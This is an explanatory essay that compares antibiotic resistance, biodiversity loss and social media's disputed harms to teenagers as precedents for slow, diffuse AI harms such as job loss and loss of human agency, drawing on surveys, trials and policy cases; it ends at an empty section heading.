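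## Why the public misunderstands antibiotic resistance

Unlike overeating, which mainly harms the person who overeats, taking antibiotics for a cold harms other people by making the drugs slightly less likely to work for them. The patient gains nothing, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics kill only bacteria. Most survey respondents miss the harm to others because they think the patient's body, rather than the bacteria, becomes resistant.

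### How resistance builds

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and a thousand of them carry a gene that lets them survive a particular drug. A course of the drug kills all but one in 100,000 of the others. That leaves about 10,000 ordinary bacteria and the 1,000 resistant ones, so the resistant share has risen from one in a million to one in eleven. The first course seemed to work, but if the survivors grow back to a billion and the patient takes the same drug again, the second course will fail because about 90 million bacteria will survive, almost all of them resistant.

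In real infections, the immune system usually kills the bacteria that survive the antibiotic, and resistant bacteria often grow more slowly than others when no drug is present. But antibiotics also reach harmless gut bacteria, which can pass resistance genes to dangerous ones, and resistant bacteria spread from person to person. Every use adds a little to resistance, including uses that save lives. The patient benefits within days, while the resistance harms strangers, many of whom will not fall ill for years.

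### Counting the deaths

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated that resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths in 2021, and that resistance caused 1.14 million of them. The smaller figure counts only people who would have lived if the same infection had responded to drugs.

The researchers forecast 39.1 million deaths caused by resistance between 2025 and 2050, or about 1.5 million a year, with a 95 per cent uncertainty interval of 33.0 to 46.0 million. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the forecast leaves out any new resistant strains that might emerge and relies on sparse data from many poor countries and from almost everywhere before 2000.

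The forecast is also easy to misread. Deaths rise in it mainly because the world's population will be larger and older. Naghavi and colleagues expect the age-adjusted death rate to fall from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. So whether resistance is getting worse, and therefore counts as a creeping risk, depends on what one measures. The table shows why deaths involving resistant infections rose so little between 1990 and 2019.

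| What changed | Effect on annual deaths |
|---|---|
| Larger population | +1,740,000 |
| Older population | +792,000 |
| Lower death rate from sepsis | −3,090,000 |
| Different types of infection | −181,000 |
| Different bacteria causing them | +227,000 |
| More of those bacteria resistant | +675,000 |
| **Total** | **+163,000** |

Vaccines, clean water and better hospital care prevented so many deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that they nearly offset the increase from all other factors. Greater resistance alone would have added 675,000 deaths a year, but someone who looked only at the total would have seen hardly any change.

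Death records also hide the problem. Naghavi and colleagues give the example of a cancer patient who has chemotherapy through a tube in a vein, catches a bloodstream infection from it and dies. Official statistics assign each death to one underlying cause, so they count hers as a cancer death. Her family may well describe it the same way.

### The body or the bacteria

The World Health Organization (WHO) surveyed people in 12 countries in 2015. According to CIDRAP's *WHO survey shows antibiotic resistance myths common* (2015), 76 per cent thought antibiotic resistance occurs when the body becomes resistant to the drugs. Infection Control Today reported that 66 per cent thought people who take their antibiotics as prescribed are not at risk of a resistant infection, and 44 per cent thought resistance was a problem only for people who take antibiotics regularly. WHO included only two countries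 from each of its regions and warned, as VietNamNet reported, that the results do not represent the world.

A 2016 systematic review by McCullough and colleagues found the same confusion between bodies and bacteria. Monnet, Safrany and colleagues (2016) complained in a published comment that the review had left out two very large European Commission surveys, which used random samples. *Public knowledge, beliefs and behaviours related to antimicrobial resistance and antibiotics* (Shields, Epton and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, covers 33 studies in high-income countries. Across the nine studies that measured this belief, an average of 83 per cent of respondents thought that people can become resistant to antibiotics (range 62 to 92 per cent). This is a simple average of studies that mostly did not use random samples, so the exact figure means little, but even the lowest result is a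 clear majority.

In five of the studies, an average of only 22 per cent of people did not know that bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics. Many people therefore seem to believe that both bodies and bacteria can become resistant.

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and can spread between people, so a man who has not taken an antibiotic for 20 years can go into hospital for a new hip and catch a resistant infection from the patient in the next bed. It is natural to think that the patient's body becomes resistant instead, since bodies do get used to coffee, alcohol and some painkillers. If antibiotics worked like that, only heavy users would suffer, and nobody's prescription would affect anyone else.

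But the mistaken belief that the body itself becomes resistant might also make some people more careful. A woman who believes this has a selfish reason to save antibiotics for a serious illness, and she may find that more persuasive than a warning about strangers. She is also partly right. A 2010 review by Costelloe and colleagues found that patients can carry more resistant bacteria for up to a year after taking antibiotics, so an unnecessary course may well make her next infection harder to treat. Correcting her misunderstanding would therefore not necessarily change what she does.

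Many people also feel powerless. WHO reported that 57 per cent of respondents to the 2015 survey felt there was not much they could do to stop resistance, and 64 per cent believed medical experts would solve the problem before it became too serious. This confidence in experts may be too optimistic, but a person acting alone can indeed do little to stop resistance. Shields and colleagues quote a participant in Greece who saw the problem as collective and said, "My individual practice is not enough."

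### Changing the words

Some campaigners think the way experts talk about resistance is part of the problem. The health charity Wellcome tested messages with 12,000 people in seven countries for its report *Reframing Resistance*. The press release, *Stop talking about the ‘antibiotic apocalypse’, report warns*, advised communicators to explain that bacteria develop the resistance, tell stories of people it is already harming, and present the problem as solvable. Telling such stories may not help much, since Hart and colleagues found no significant advantage for appeals about one person.

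In *Existing terminology related to antimicrobial resistance fails to evoke risk perceptions*, Krockow, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compared six names for antimicrobial resistance. They asked 237 Americans and 924 Britons to rate 40 health terms for risk on a seven-point scale. Later in the same session, participants saw a list of 80 terms and had to identify the ones they had rated.

| Term | Average risk rating | Share who remembered it |
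|---|---|---|
| Drug-resistant infections | 5.88 | 82% |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5.69 | 91% |
| Superbugs | 5.60 | 88% |
| Bacterial resistance | 5.14 | 89% |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 4.93 | 83% |
| AMR | 4.13 | 81% |

"Cancer" scored 6.65. The abbreviation "AMR", which experts use for antimicrobial resistance, was among the least alarming of all 40 terms, probably because people didn't know what it stood for. Its ratings clustered around the midpoint of 4, with about half the spread of the other five names, as one would expect if most participants had no opinion. Krockow and colleagues want a new name, but they think "antibiotic resistance" is the best of the existing ones overall.

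Grailey, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Differing terminology used to describe antimicrobial resistance can influence comprehension*, tested whether a better name changes what people intend to do. They randomly showed 4,296 British adults one of four posters that differed only in the title. Compared with "Antimicrobial Resistance – AMR", the title "Antibiotic Resistance" raised the average score for taking the problem seriously from 81.0 to 86.3 per cent, and the share of correct answers about it from 63.3 to 66.0 per cent. But with every title, 8.4 to 8.8 per cent of people said they would be likely to ask for antibiotics for a cough and sore throat. All four posters told readers to use antibiotics only when needed, which may have kept that share low in every group.

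Grailey and colleagues also report that two of the titles made people less likely to say they would stop a course early. This result is of borderline significance at best and comes from only the 376 people who had said they would ask for antibiotics.

Some of the public's confusion about antibiotic resistance may come from expert advice. Patients are usually told to finish every course, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that every dose adds to resistance. In 2017 Llewelyn and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that there was little evidence that stopping early causes resistance, and that taking antibiotics for longer than necessary gives bacteria more exposure to them. Finishing the course still matters for some infections, such as tuberculosis.

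### What changed prescribing

*Antibiotic Use in Communities* summarises surveys in which people who know more about antibiotics tend to report using them better. Well-informed people may differ in other ways, so this does not show that teaching people changes their behaviour. Comparisons between countries can show the opposite pattern. In the studies from Singapore that Shields and colleagues reviewed, people got an average of 55 per cent of questions about resistance wrong, but only 10 per cent reported misusing antibiotics. In the Saudi studies, people got 39 per cent wrong and 38 per cent reported misuse. The studies asked different questions, so this is weak evidence, but how easily people can get antibiotics may matter more than what they know about them.

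People can worry about antibiotic resistance and still ask for a prescription every winter if they are unsure what antibiotics treat. Participants in *The impacts of knowledge and attitude on behavior of antibiotic use* were worried about resistance but had no firm view on whether antibiotics worked against the common cold.

Measures aimed at doctors have stronger evidence behind them. In a trial that Hallsworth and colleagues published in 2016, England's chief medical officer wrote to half of 1,581 general practices with high prescribing rates, telling them that most practices nearby prescribed fewer antibiotics. Over the next six months, the practices that received the letter prescribed 3.3 per cent less than those that did not. The researchers also sent some practices leaflets and posters for patients, but these had no significant effect.

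Meeker and colleagues tested a more demanding measure in American clinics, requiring some doctors to type a justification that would appear in the patient's record when they prescribed antibiotics for illnesses that don't need them. These doctors' rate of unnecessary prescribing fell from 23 to 5 per cent over 18 months. The rate also fell from 24 to 13 per cent among doctors who received no such prompt, so the requirement accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop.

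Rules can also reduce useless prescriptions. In 2000 South Korea stopped most doctors from selling the drugs they prescribed. Park and colleagues found that the share of patients with viral illnesses who received antibiotics then fell from 81 to 73 per cent, which still left many useless prescriptions.

The strongest evidence for public campaigns comes from France, where antibiotic prescriptions fell by about a quarter in the five years after a national campaign began in 2002. But the French programme also trained doctors and gave them quick tests for bacterial sore throats, and the researchers had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the advertising contributed.

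The English letter worked without alarming any patients. This counts against the claim that societies respond too little unless the public feels urgency. But someone still has to decide to send the letter and pay for the programme. CIDRAP's *Experts urge better antimicrobial resistance messaging* reports Wellcome's view that governments had taken few concrete steps partly because the public was not pressing them to. Naghavi and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which only 11.3 per cent of countries were funding their national plans on resistance, though they attribute this to limited money and staff as well as uneven political support.

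### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some gradual AI harms would likewise appear long after the benefits. Employers who stop hiring beginners save money this year, but a decade later they face a shortage of experienced staff, which also affects employers who kept training people.

Effective antibiotics are also a shared resource, which everyone uses and nobody owns. Trust in recordings is similar. Other people's fakes can harm a tenant, for example, by making it easier for her landlord to claim that her video of a flooded kitchen was made with AI. Assuming that fakes harm only gullible people is much the same mistake as thinking that resistance affects only regular users of antibiotics. The parallel is imperfect because every course of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria, whereas most uses of AI do not produce fakes, and some help people check what is true. Total use of AI is therefore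 a much worse guide to the harm than total use of antibiotics is.

Antibiotics and AI are both useful, so using less of them is not always better. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, including deaths unrelated to resistance. They estimate that new drugs against one major group of bacteria would prevent 11 million. A campaign that persuaded everyone to take fewer antibiotics would harm people who already can't get them.

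AI harms could also be recorded under another cause, as the cancer patient's infection was. If an official trusts a program's recommendation and wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the file may show only the official's mistake. If a local newspaper goes bankrupt because it lost its readers to AI summaries, the statistics will count it as an ordinary bankruptcy.

The comparison is weakest on measurement, especially for epistemic degradation. A laboratory technician can place a disc of antibiotic on a plate of bacteria and see the next day whether the bacteria have grown right up to it. Researchers can then compare patients with resistant and non-resistant infections, and biologists agree on how resistance arises. Researchers have no comparable test for a decline in public knowledge and no agreed account of how one happens. If the share of people who believed a false claim about vaccines rose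 from 20 to 30 per cent, researchers could blame chatbots, a popular politician or worse science teaching, and would have no laboratory test to decide between them.

AI also has no equivalent of the prescriber, because anyone can open a chatbot without approval. Health officials in England could write to the practices that prescribed the most antibiotics because patients need a doctor's approval to get them and the health service counts every prescription. The closest substitutes for prescribers are employers, schools and public agencies, which decide how their staff and pupils use AI at work or in class but have little control over how they use it at home.

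## Why biodiversity loss gets less attention than climate change

Biodiversity is the variety of living things, including the number of species, the genetic variety within each species and the variety of habitats. Its loss, like climate change, is slow, global and hard to reverse, and governments agreed a treaty on each problem for the 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro. Newspapers now write much more about climate change. Slowness can't explain the difference, since the two problems share it, so comparing them may show what else makes people notice a creeping risk.

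### How large the gap is

*Our House Is Burning* (Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues, 2018) compared coverage of climate change and biodiversity in 12 American, Canadian and British newspapers from 1991 to 2016. It counted articles that contained "climate change", "global warming" or "IPCC" (the United Nations' climate science panel), and articles that contained "biodiversity", "ecosystem services", "endangered species" or "IPBES" (the equivalent panel for biodiversity). Climate change had 3.3 times as many articles over the whole period. There was no significant difference before 2000, and the ratio peaked in 2016 at eight times, which is the better-known figure.

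The size of the gap depends on the search terms. Veríssimo, MacMillan and colleagues (2014), in *Has Climate Change Taken Prominence over Biodiversity Conservation?*, searched the eight American and British newspapers in that group for articles containing "conservation" together with a word such as "wildlife", "habitat" or "environment". By this measure, biodiversity got more coverage until 2005, and afterwards the gap was much smaller. The broader search finds stories about pandas that never mention biodiversity, but probably also some about saving energy.

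The table compares these counts with other measures. Its *Guardian* figures come from Zaccai and Adams (2012), *How far are biodiversity loss and climate change similar as policy issues?*, and its research and funding figures come from Veríssimo and colleagues.

| Measure | Climate change | Biodiversity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in 12 newspapers, narrow search, 1991–2016 | – | – | 3.3 |
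| Share of articles in 8 newspapers, broad search, after 2007 | 1.38% | 0.51% | 2.7 |
| Articles tagged with the topic on the *Guardian* website, 2010 | 9,647 | 428 | 23 |
| Share of scientific papers, 2010 | 0.49% | 0.35% | 1.4 |
| Share of US National Science Foundation funding, around 2010 | 8.11% | 0.65% | 12 |
| Share of World Bank project funding, typical year | 4.52% | 0.06% | 75 |

The World Bank's figures are a poor measure of attention, because a power station costs far more than a nature reserve. The figures for scientific papers are more informative, and they show that scientists were publishing almost as much about biodiversity as about climate change, so journalists did not lack material. Legagneux and colleagues found that press coverage of climate change rose along with research on it, whereas coverage of biodiversity was not linked to the amount of research.

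The gap between biodiversity loss and climate change seems to be more in salience than in concern. *Free word association analysis of German laypeople's perception of biodiversity* (Eylering, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 73 per cent of Germans said conserving biodiversity was important to them. In the European Commission's 2025 survey, people in the European Union ranked even climate change behind war and poverty among the world's most serious problems, tied for third with the economy.

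### Too many explanations for two cases

Zaccai and Adams list nine differences between the two issues, including how easily people can measure them, picture them and do something about them. They drew the list from wide reading and did not test it formally. Comparing only these two issues can't show which of the nine differences matter, so better evidence has to come from changes over time and comparisons between countries, species and events.

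Climate change and biodiversity loss received similar coverage in the 1990s, even though scientists could already measure carbon dioxide and everyone experienced weather. Those features of climate change can't by themselves explain a gap that opened later, though they may have begun to matter once something else changed.

### A single number and a single target

Carbon dioxide gives climate policy a common unit, because a tonne of it has much the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a lorry in Texas or a kiln in India. Biodiversity has no equivalent unit for adding the loss of a beetle species in Borneo to the ploughing-up of a meadow in Kent. Conservationists have composite measures such as the Living Planet Index, but none is as simple as global temperature.

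Climate change also has a well-known target, to limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C. Action on biodiversity is harder to summarise. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Nature in global governance*, David Obura, the marine scientist who chairs IPBES, describes more than 70 possible responses whose value depends on local conditions.

Both features separate the two issues, but the evidence that they cause the gap in attention is weak. The gap opened long before the 2015 Paris Agreement made those temperatures famous, so the target at most helped to widen it. Biodiversity has had targets too. In 2002 governments promised to slow biodiversity loss significantly by 2010, which was too vague to make a good headline. In 2022 they agreed to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030, which is as easy to remember as 1.5°C. If simple targets attract attention, coverage of biodiversity should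 have risen since 2022, and researchers could check this by extending the newspaper counts.

### Conferences, fires and a royal baby

Legagneux and colleagues listed 66 notable events in advance and looked for peaks in coverage that matched them. They matched 14 of 17 peaks in climate change coverage to events, but only 5 of 15 peaks in biodiversity coverage. This supports the idea that climate change gets attention because it produces events.

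However, many of these events were conferences and reports, which biodiversity also has. Unlike UN climate conferences, major biodiversity meetings mostly didn't make the news. In May 2019, IPBES warned that a million species faced extinction, on the same day the Duchess of Sussex gave birth. According to DW's *Urgent biodiversity loss warnings fall flat* (2019), news of the birth kept the report off the front pages of all but two of Britain's national newspapers. Worldwide, people searched for the duchess's name 31 times as often as for "biodiversity".

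Governments can also draw news coverage to biodiversity by promoting an awareness day. In *Public interest in biodiversity and climate change*, Tong, Lenda and colleagues (2026) identified the periods between 2011 and 2022 when internet searches peaked in China and the United Kingdom, and read ten prominent news items from each. The International Day for Biological Diversity featured in the Chinese news after the government promoted it heavily, but did not appear in the British items. Since the day is the same in both countries, the difference must come from how governments and journalists treated it.

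Disasters don't guarantee attention either. In 2025 fires destroyed whole neighbourhoods in Los Angeles and a heatwave killed more than 24,000 people in Europe, yet global coverage of climate change fell by 14 per cent, according to CU Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). MeCCO, the university's media observatory, put coverage 38 per cent below its 2021 peak. It might have fallen further without the disasters. In Australia, *The 2026 Oceania Report of the MJA–Lancet Countdown* (2026) found that the number of articles on climate and health had fallen by 60 per cent since 2022, though they still tended to follow extreme weather and official announcements. Events seem to affect the timing of newspaper coverage more than its amount over many years.

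### Many local causes

Most sources of climate change act through the same few gases, but the causes of biodiversity loss have less in common. Legal Planet's *What Threatens Biodiversity?* (2016) describes a study of 8,688 threatened or near-threatened species. Overexploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging, affected 72 per cent of them, farming 62 per cent and climate change 19 per cent. Many species face several threats at once, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

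This clear difference between the two issues would make biodiversity loss harder to explain in a short article. There is better evidence that it confuses people about causes than that it makes them pay less attention. Eylering and colleagues asked 130 Germans what came to mind when they read "biodiversity loss". Climate change was the second most common answer, after species extinction. Changes in land use and invasive species, two of the main causes, were not among the common answers.

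Web pages show a similar bias. Jarić, Bellard and colleagues (2020), in *Societal attention toward extinction threats*, searched for the scientific names of threatened animals in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Pages about an animal were more likely to mention climate change than invasive species, although invasive species have apparently caused more extinctions so far. Searches for scientific names miss most popular writing, so the result may not apply to newspapers. But it suggests that people who think about biodiversity loss often connect it with climate change, the environmental problem they already know. A donor who makes this connection might pay for solar panels to help frogs whose marsh is being drained.

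### Unfamiliar species and weak ties to daily life

Many people don't know the word "biodiversity". In a 2007 survey of the European Union that Zaccai and Adams cite, 35 per cent had never heard it and another 30 per cent had heard it but didn't know what it meant. Part of the measured gap in attention may therefore be due to vocabulary. Someone who wonders why she sees fewer bees will probably search for "bees", and a study that counts searches for "biodiversity" won't count that search.

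Zaccai and Adams also argue that everyone experiences climate through the weather, while most people live in cities and rarely notice the loss of a distant forest. If a fishery collapses, supermarkets buy from another one. People can respond to climate change by insulating a house or flying less, but they have no equally obvious way to protect a beetle species. These differences are real, but experiencing the weather does not always raise concern about climate change. Legagneux and colleagues cite evidence that a cool summer can lower concern. The shifting baselines described earlier can also make people stop remarking on unusual temperatures.

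Media coverage also seems to influence which animals people want to save more than daily contact does. *Children Prioritize Virtual Exotic Biodiversity over Local Biodiversity* found that French children mostly wanted to protect a few famous and usually foreign mammals, though most had probably seen a hedgehog or a sparrow long before they saw a tiger. Unfamiliarity may explain why people ignore most species, but it doesn't explain why biodiversity as a whole gets less coverage than climate change, since greenhouse gases are invisible and people have no attachment to them.

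### Organised interests

Cutting emissions affects energy companies, carmakers and almost every firm that buys fuel. These firms hire lobbyists, and the ministers responsible for their industries attend summits. Companies and campaigners opposed to climate policy also helped keep climate change in the news, because journalists reported the dispute. Legagneux and colleagues suggest that the dispute increased coverage but left the public confused about the science.

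Zaccai and Adams say that biodiversity policy involves weaker ministries than climate policy and no business interests of comparable size. To illustrate, they searched the website of the International Organization for Standardization and found 196 standards for energy and none for biodiversity. But they may underrate farming, fishing and forestry, which are well organised in many countries. Nature also has supporters, such as the National Trust, which looks after countryside and historic buildings in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and had about 3 million members when they wrote.

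A better version of this explanation is that an issue makes news when a policy threatens people with the power to oppose it. In the early 1990s the northern spotted owl became national news in the United States because protecting it meant less logging and fewer timber jobs. The Kyoto Protocol, which obliged rich countries to limit emissions, took effect in 2005, the year climate change overtook biodiversity in Veríssimo and colleagues' count.

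This explanation fits the timing better than the others, but the fit is far from proof. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in the same year, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out the next. The IPCC had also had time to become known, since governments created it in 1988 and IPBES only in 2012. Legagneux and colleagues note that coverage of climate change took off 10 to 15 years after the IPCC began. On the same timetable, coverage of biodiversity would take off between 2022 and 2027.

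### Striking species and sudden die-offs

The news covers some species far more than others. *Online Monitoring of Global Attitudes Towards Wildlife* (2020) found articles about lions, tigers, elephants and rhinos on more than 90 per cent of days. Orchids received little coverage, although there are more than 20,000 species, many of them traded. Coverage also varies by region. According to *Automating the Analysis of Public Saliency and Attitudes towards Biodiversity* (2024), gorillas get attention worldwide, while pangolins, which are heavily poached scaly mammals, get it mainly in South-East Asia.

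The saiga, an antelope of the Central Asian steppe, usually makes the news when large numbers die at once. In 2015 a bacterial infection killed about 200,000 in Kazakhstan within weeks. Poachers had done more damage in the years after the Soviet Union broke up, and by the early 2000s the species had shrunk by more than 90 per cent. Its numbers were growing again before the die-off and have grown strongly since. Someone who read only the reports of die-offs would have missed both the earlier collapse and the recovery.

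People may also pay attention to an animal without paying attention to its decline. *Natural history films raise species awareness* reports that conservation made up 6 per cent of the script of the BBC series *Planet Earth II* and was mentioned in fewer than 1 per cent of tweets about the series. Rarity isn't always enough to attract attention either. Rice's whale became the most endangered great whale when scientists identified it as a separate species, but *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species* found that this did not start a cycle of news coverage.

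### Job loss and loss of agency

Among AI harms, economic displacement is more like climate change, and loss of agency is more like biodiversity loss. Governments publish employment figures every month, everyone knows what unemployment is, and unions and employers argue about it in public. Jobs that are never advertised are harder to count, but they still affect total employment, which economists know how to measure. Loss of agency might mean that a tenant can't find a human to hear her appeal, that a doctor no longer trusts her own diagnosis or that a parliament passes laws its members don't understand, and nobody knows how to combine such different harms into one measure.

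The parallel suggests that loss of agency could receive much less attention than job loss even if both happened at the same speed. Travis M.'s survey provides some evidence for this, since people worried more about AI eliminating jobs than about humans gradually ceding decisions to it. But "loss of agency" may have the same problem as "biodiversity", because it is an expert's name for something people describe in other ways. The Germans in Brauner and colleagues' survey rated AI making political decisions as riskier than AI destroying many jobs. Researchers measuring attention to loss of agency should therefore also count articles about computers rejecting benefit claims, as Veríssimo and colleagues counted articles about wildlife.

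If organised interests matter as much as the timing suggests, loss of agency will become news when it threatens people who can organise, such as judges or civil servants who start losing decisions to software. Coverage might then focus on their jobs. Retraining displaced officials would help them, but a tenant affected by the software's decision would still have no one to appeal to.

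## Social media's disputed harms as a precedent

Social media is a closer comparison for AI than antibiotics or vanishing species. A few companies provide it, it adapts to each user, and it reached most people before anyone had measured its effects. In about fifteen years it went from being widely admired to facing thousands of lawsuits and a national age limit. People may have been slow to recognise a real harm, or they may have become alarmed before the harm was proven, as happened with some earlier new media.

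### From optimism to age limits

In 2011 many journalists credited Facebook and Twitter with helping protesters overthrow the governments of Tunisia and Egypt. Warnings soon followed. In 2013 Ethan Kross and colleagues texted 82 people in Michigan five times a day for two weeks and found that the more they had used Facebook since the last text, the worse they felt. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge asked in *The Atlantic* whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. Neither warning led quickly to new laws.

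The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, had a faster effect. She died by suicide in November 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about self-harm online. Her father spoke about it publicly in January 2019, and within weeks Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. A coroner concluded in 2022 that the online material had contributed to her death, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act a year later.

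In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied from Facebook, now Meta. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The slide was weak evidence of harm because it relied on girls' own reports and had no comparison group. But it suggested that the company knew of a problem and carried on, like the chairman in Knobe's experiment. Within two weeks the company paused its plans for a children's Instagram, and in 2023 dozens of American states sued it.

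Australia's age limit has more than one origin. In the Korean-language *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, 정 and 신 link the law to appeals by the family of Charlotte, a 12-year-old who died in 2024 and whom other children had bullied at school and online. But the premier of South Australia had commissioned a draft state law months before she died. He has said his wife read *The Anxious Generation* and told him to act. The book, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, relies more on graphs than on individual victims to argue that phones and social media are to blame for teenagers' worsening mental health.

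Official advice seems to have mattered less. According to HeadTopics' *High Court hears Reddit and Digital Freedom Project challenge*, a barrister for Reddit told the court that two parliamentary inquiries had not recommended the ban and that the government's online safety commissioner had not advocated it. He was arguing against the law, so this is one side's account.

Victims and leaks therefore seem to have prompted action more than the size of the measured effects did. Research still mattered because it gave politicians a general explanation that each death seemed to fit.

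### The American trials

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The families' lawyers therefore sued over product design, such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds, attributing a diffuse harm to a specific source.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman. A judge let the verdict stand in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported the appeal a month later. A second trial, over two teenagers' claims, never reached opening statements. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled, and Snap settled during jury selection, according to Infobae's *Snapchat alcanzó un acuerdo por la demanda de adicción a redes sociales* (2026). Thousands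 of cases remain. The next test trials are due in March 2027, according to Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat's addictive features*.

State governments obtained far more money than families did. In August Meta settled with nearly every state and territory and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the sum at $17.1 billion, while other reports range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. A New Mexico judge's $25 billion penalty against Meta in October concerned data privacy and hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that the state's separate case about harm to children led to penalties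 of $942 million.

The March verdict concerned one woman, so whether or not the jurors were right about her, it is weak evidence of how many teenagers social media harms. The settlements are even weaker evidence, because a company may settle to keep its chief executive from having to testify.

### Australia's first year

Since 10 December 2025, ten large platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. *Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. Surveys of children found much smaller changes than this figure suggests. The table comes mostly from the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which compares children's answers just before the rule and about three months after it. The figures for use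 come from the same government research, as 정 and 신 report it.

| Children aged 10 to 15 and their parents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child uses social media | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child says most children their age use it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child says those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent does not know that the child uses it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

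Most children who kept their accounts did not need to trick the platform, and half said it had not yet asked their age. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents and also found little change, with more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still using a restricted platform every week. Central FM reports in *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* that daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the rule does not cover. That contrast may indicate some effect, though the groups were small.

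Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. This provides almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful, because so few stopped using it. Even if quitting improved a child's wellbeing by half a standard deviation, several times more than experiments suggest, a 4.4-percentage-point fall in use would raise average wellbeing by only 0.02 standard deviations (0.044 × 0.5), too little for a survey of about 1,000 families to detect.

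The government blames the platforms. In October its communications minister said she expected the regulator to take five of them to court, and The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reports that the maximum fine had doubled to A$109.2 million. The High Court heard two constitutional challenges in early November. Biometric Update's *Australia's High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law* reports that government lawyers cited seven risks: addictive use, poor sleep, depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts, disordered eating and worse symptoms of ADHD. The list omits bullying, which Charlotte had suffered, and researchers dispute several of the harms on it.

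Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care on 25 November without waiting for better results. *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that it takes effect in a year and requires companies to prevent harm instead of just responding to complaints. The law also covers AI chatbots. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, says companies must assess their risks every year and notify the regulator before adding potentially addictive features.

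### What the research shows

Haidt and Twenge believe social media is a major cause of the rise in mental illness among teenagers, especially girls. In US government surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2011 to about 29 per cent in 2021. The rise began as smartphones became common, and the girls who use social media most tend to report the most symptoms. Haidt also argues that phones have replaced sleep and time with friends, so even a child who stays offline finds fewer people to play with.

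The psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski agree that many teenagers are unwell but doubt that social media explains much of it. Odgers wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that researchers had looked for large effects and found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre found no general fall in wellbeing as Facebook spread through 72 countries.

Much of the dispute is about how to describe the same surveys. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed data on 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their wellbeing. Twenge and Haidt objected that this analysis combined girls with boys and social media with television. When they and their colleagues looked only at girls and social media, they found correlations of about 0.2, equivalent to about 4 per cent of the variation.

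Both percentages sound negligible, so it helps to convert them into shares of girls. Suppose half of all girls are heavy users, and half have more symptoms than the typical girl. With a correlation of 0.2, 60 per cent of heavy users and 40 per cent of light users would be in the half with more symptoms. With Orben and Przybylski's figure, the correlation is √0.004, or about 0.06, and the shares are 53 and 47 per cent. A gap of 20 points would be a serious public health problem if social media caused all of it. In a 2024 review of 143 studies covering over a million adolescents, Luisa Fassi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between time on social media and symptoms, much nearer the lower figure.

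Experiments are better at showing cause. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and Allcott led a larger team that tested Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024. The table gives the estimated harm from social media in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

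| Research | Comparison | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 experiment | Four weeks off Facebook | 0.09 |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 experiment | Six weeks off Facebook | 0.06 |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 experiment | Six weeks off Instagram | 0.04 |
| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook arrives at a college | 0.085 |
| Ferguson | 27 experiments pooled | 0.09, not clearly different from zero |

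Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied to Ferguson that very short experiments mostly measure withdrawal, and that longer ones show more benefit from quitting. None of the experiments by Allcott's teams tested 13-year-olds. In the 2020 experiment, the benefit of leaving Instagram was greatest for women under 25, at about 0.11, which suggests that results for adults could understate the harm to girls.

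### Why the question stays open

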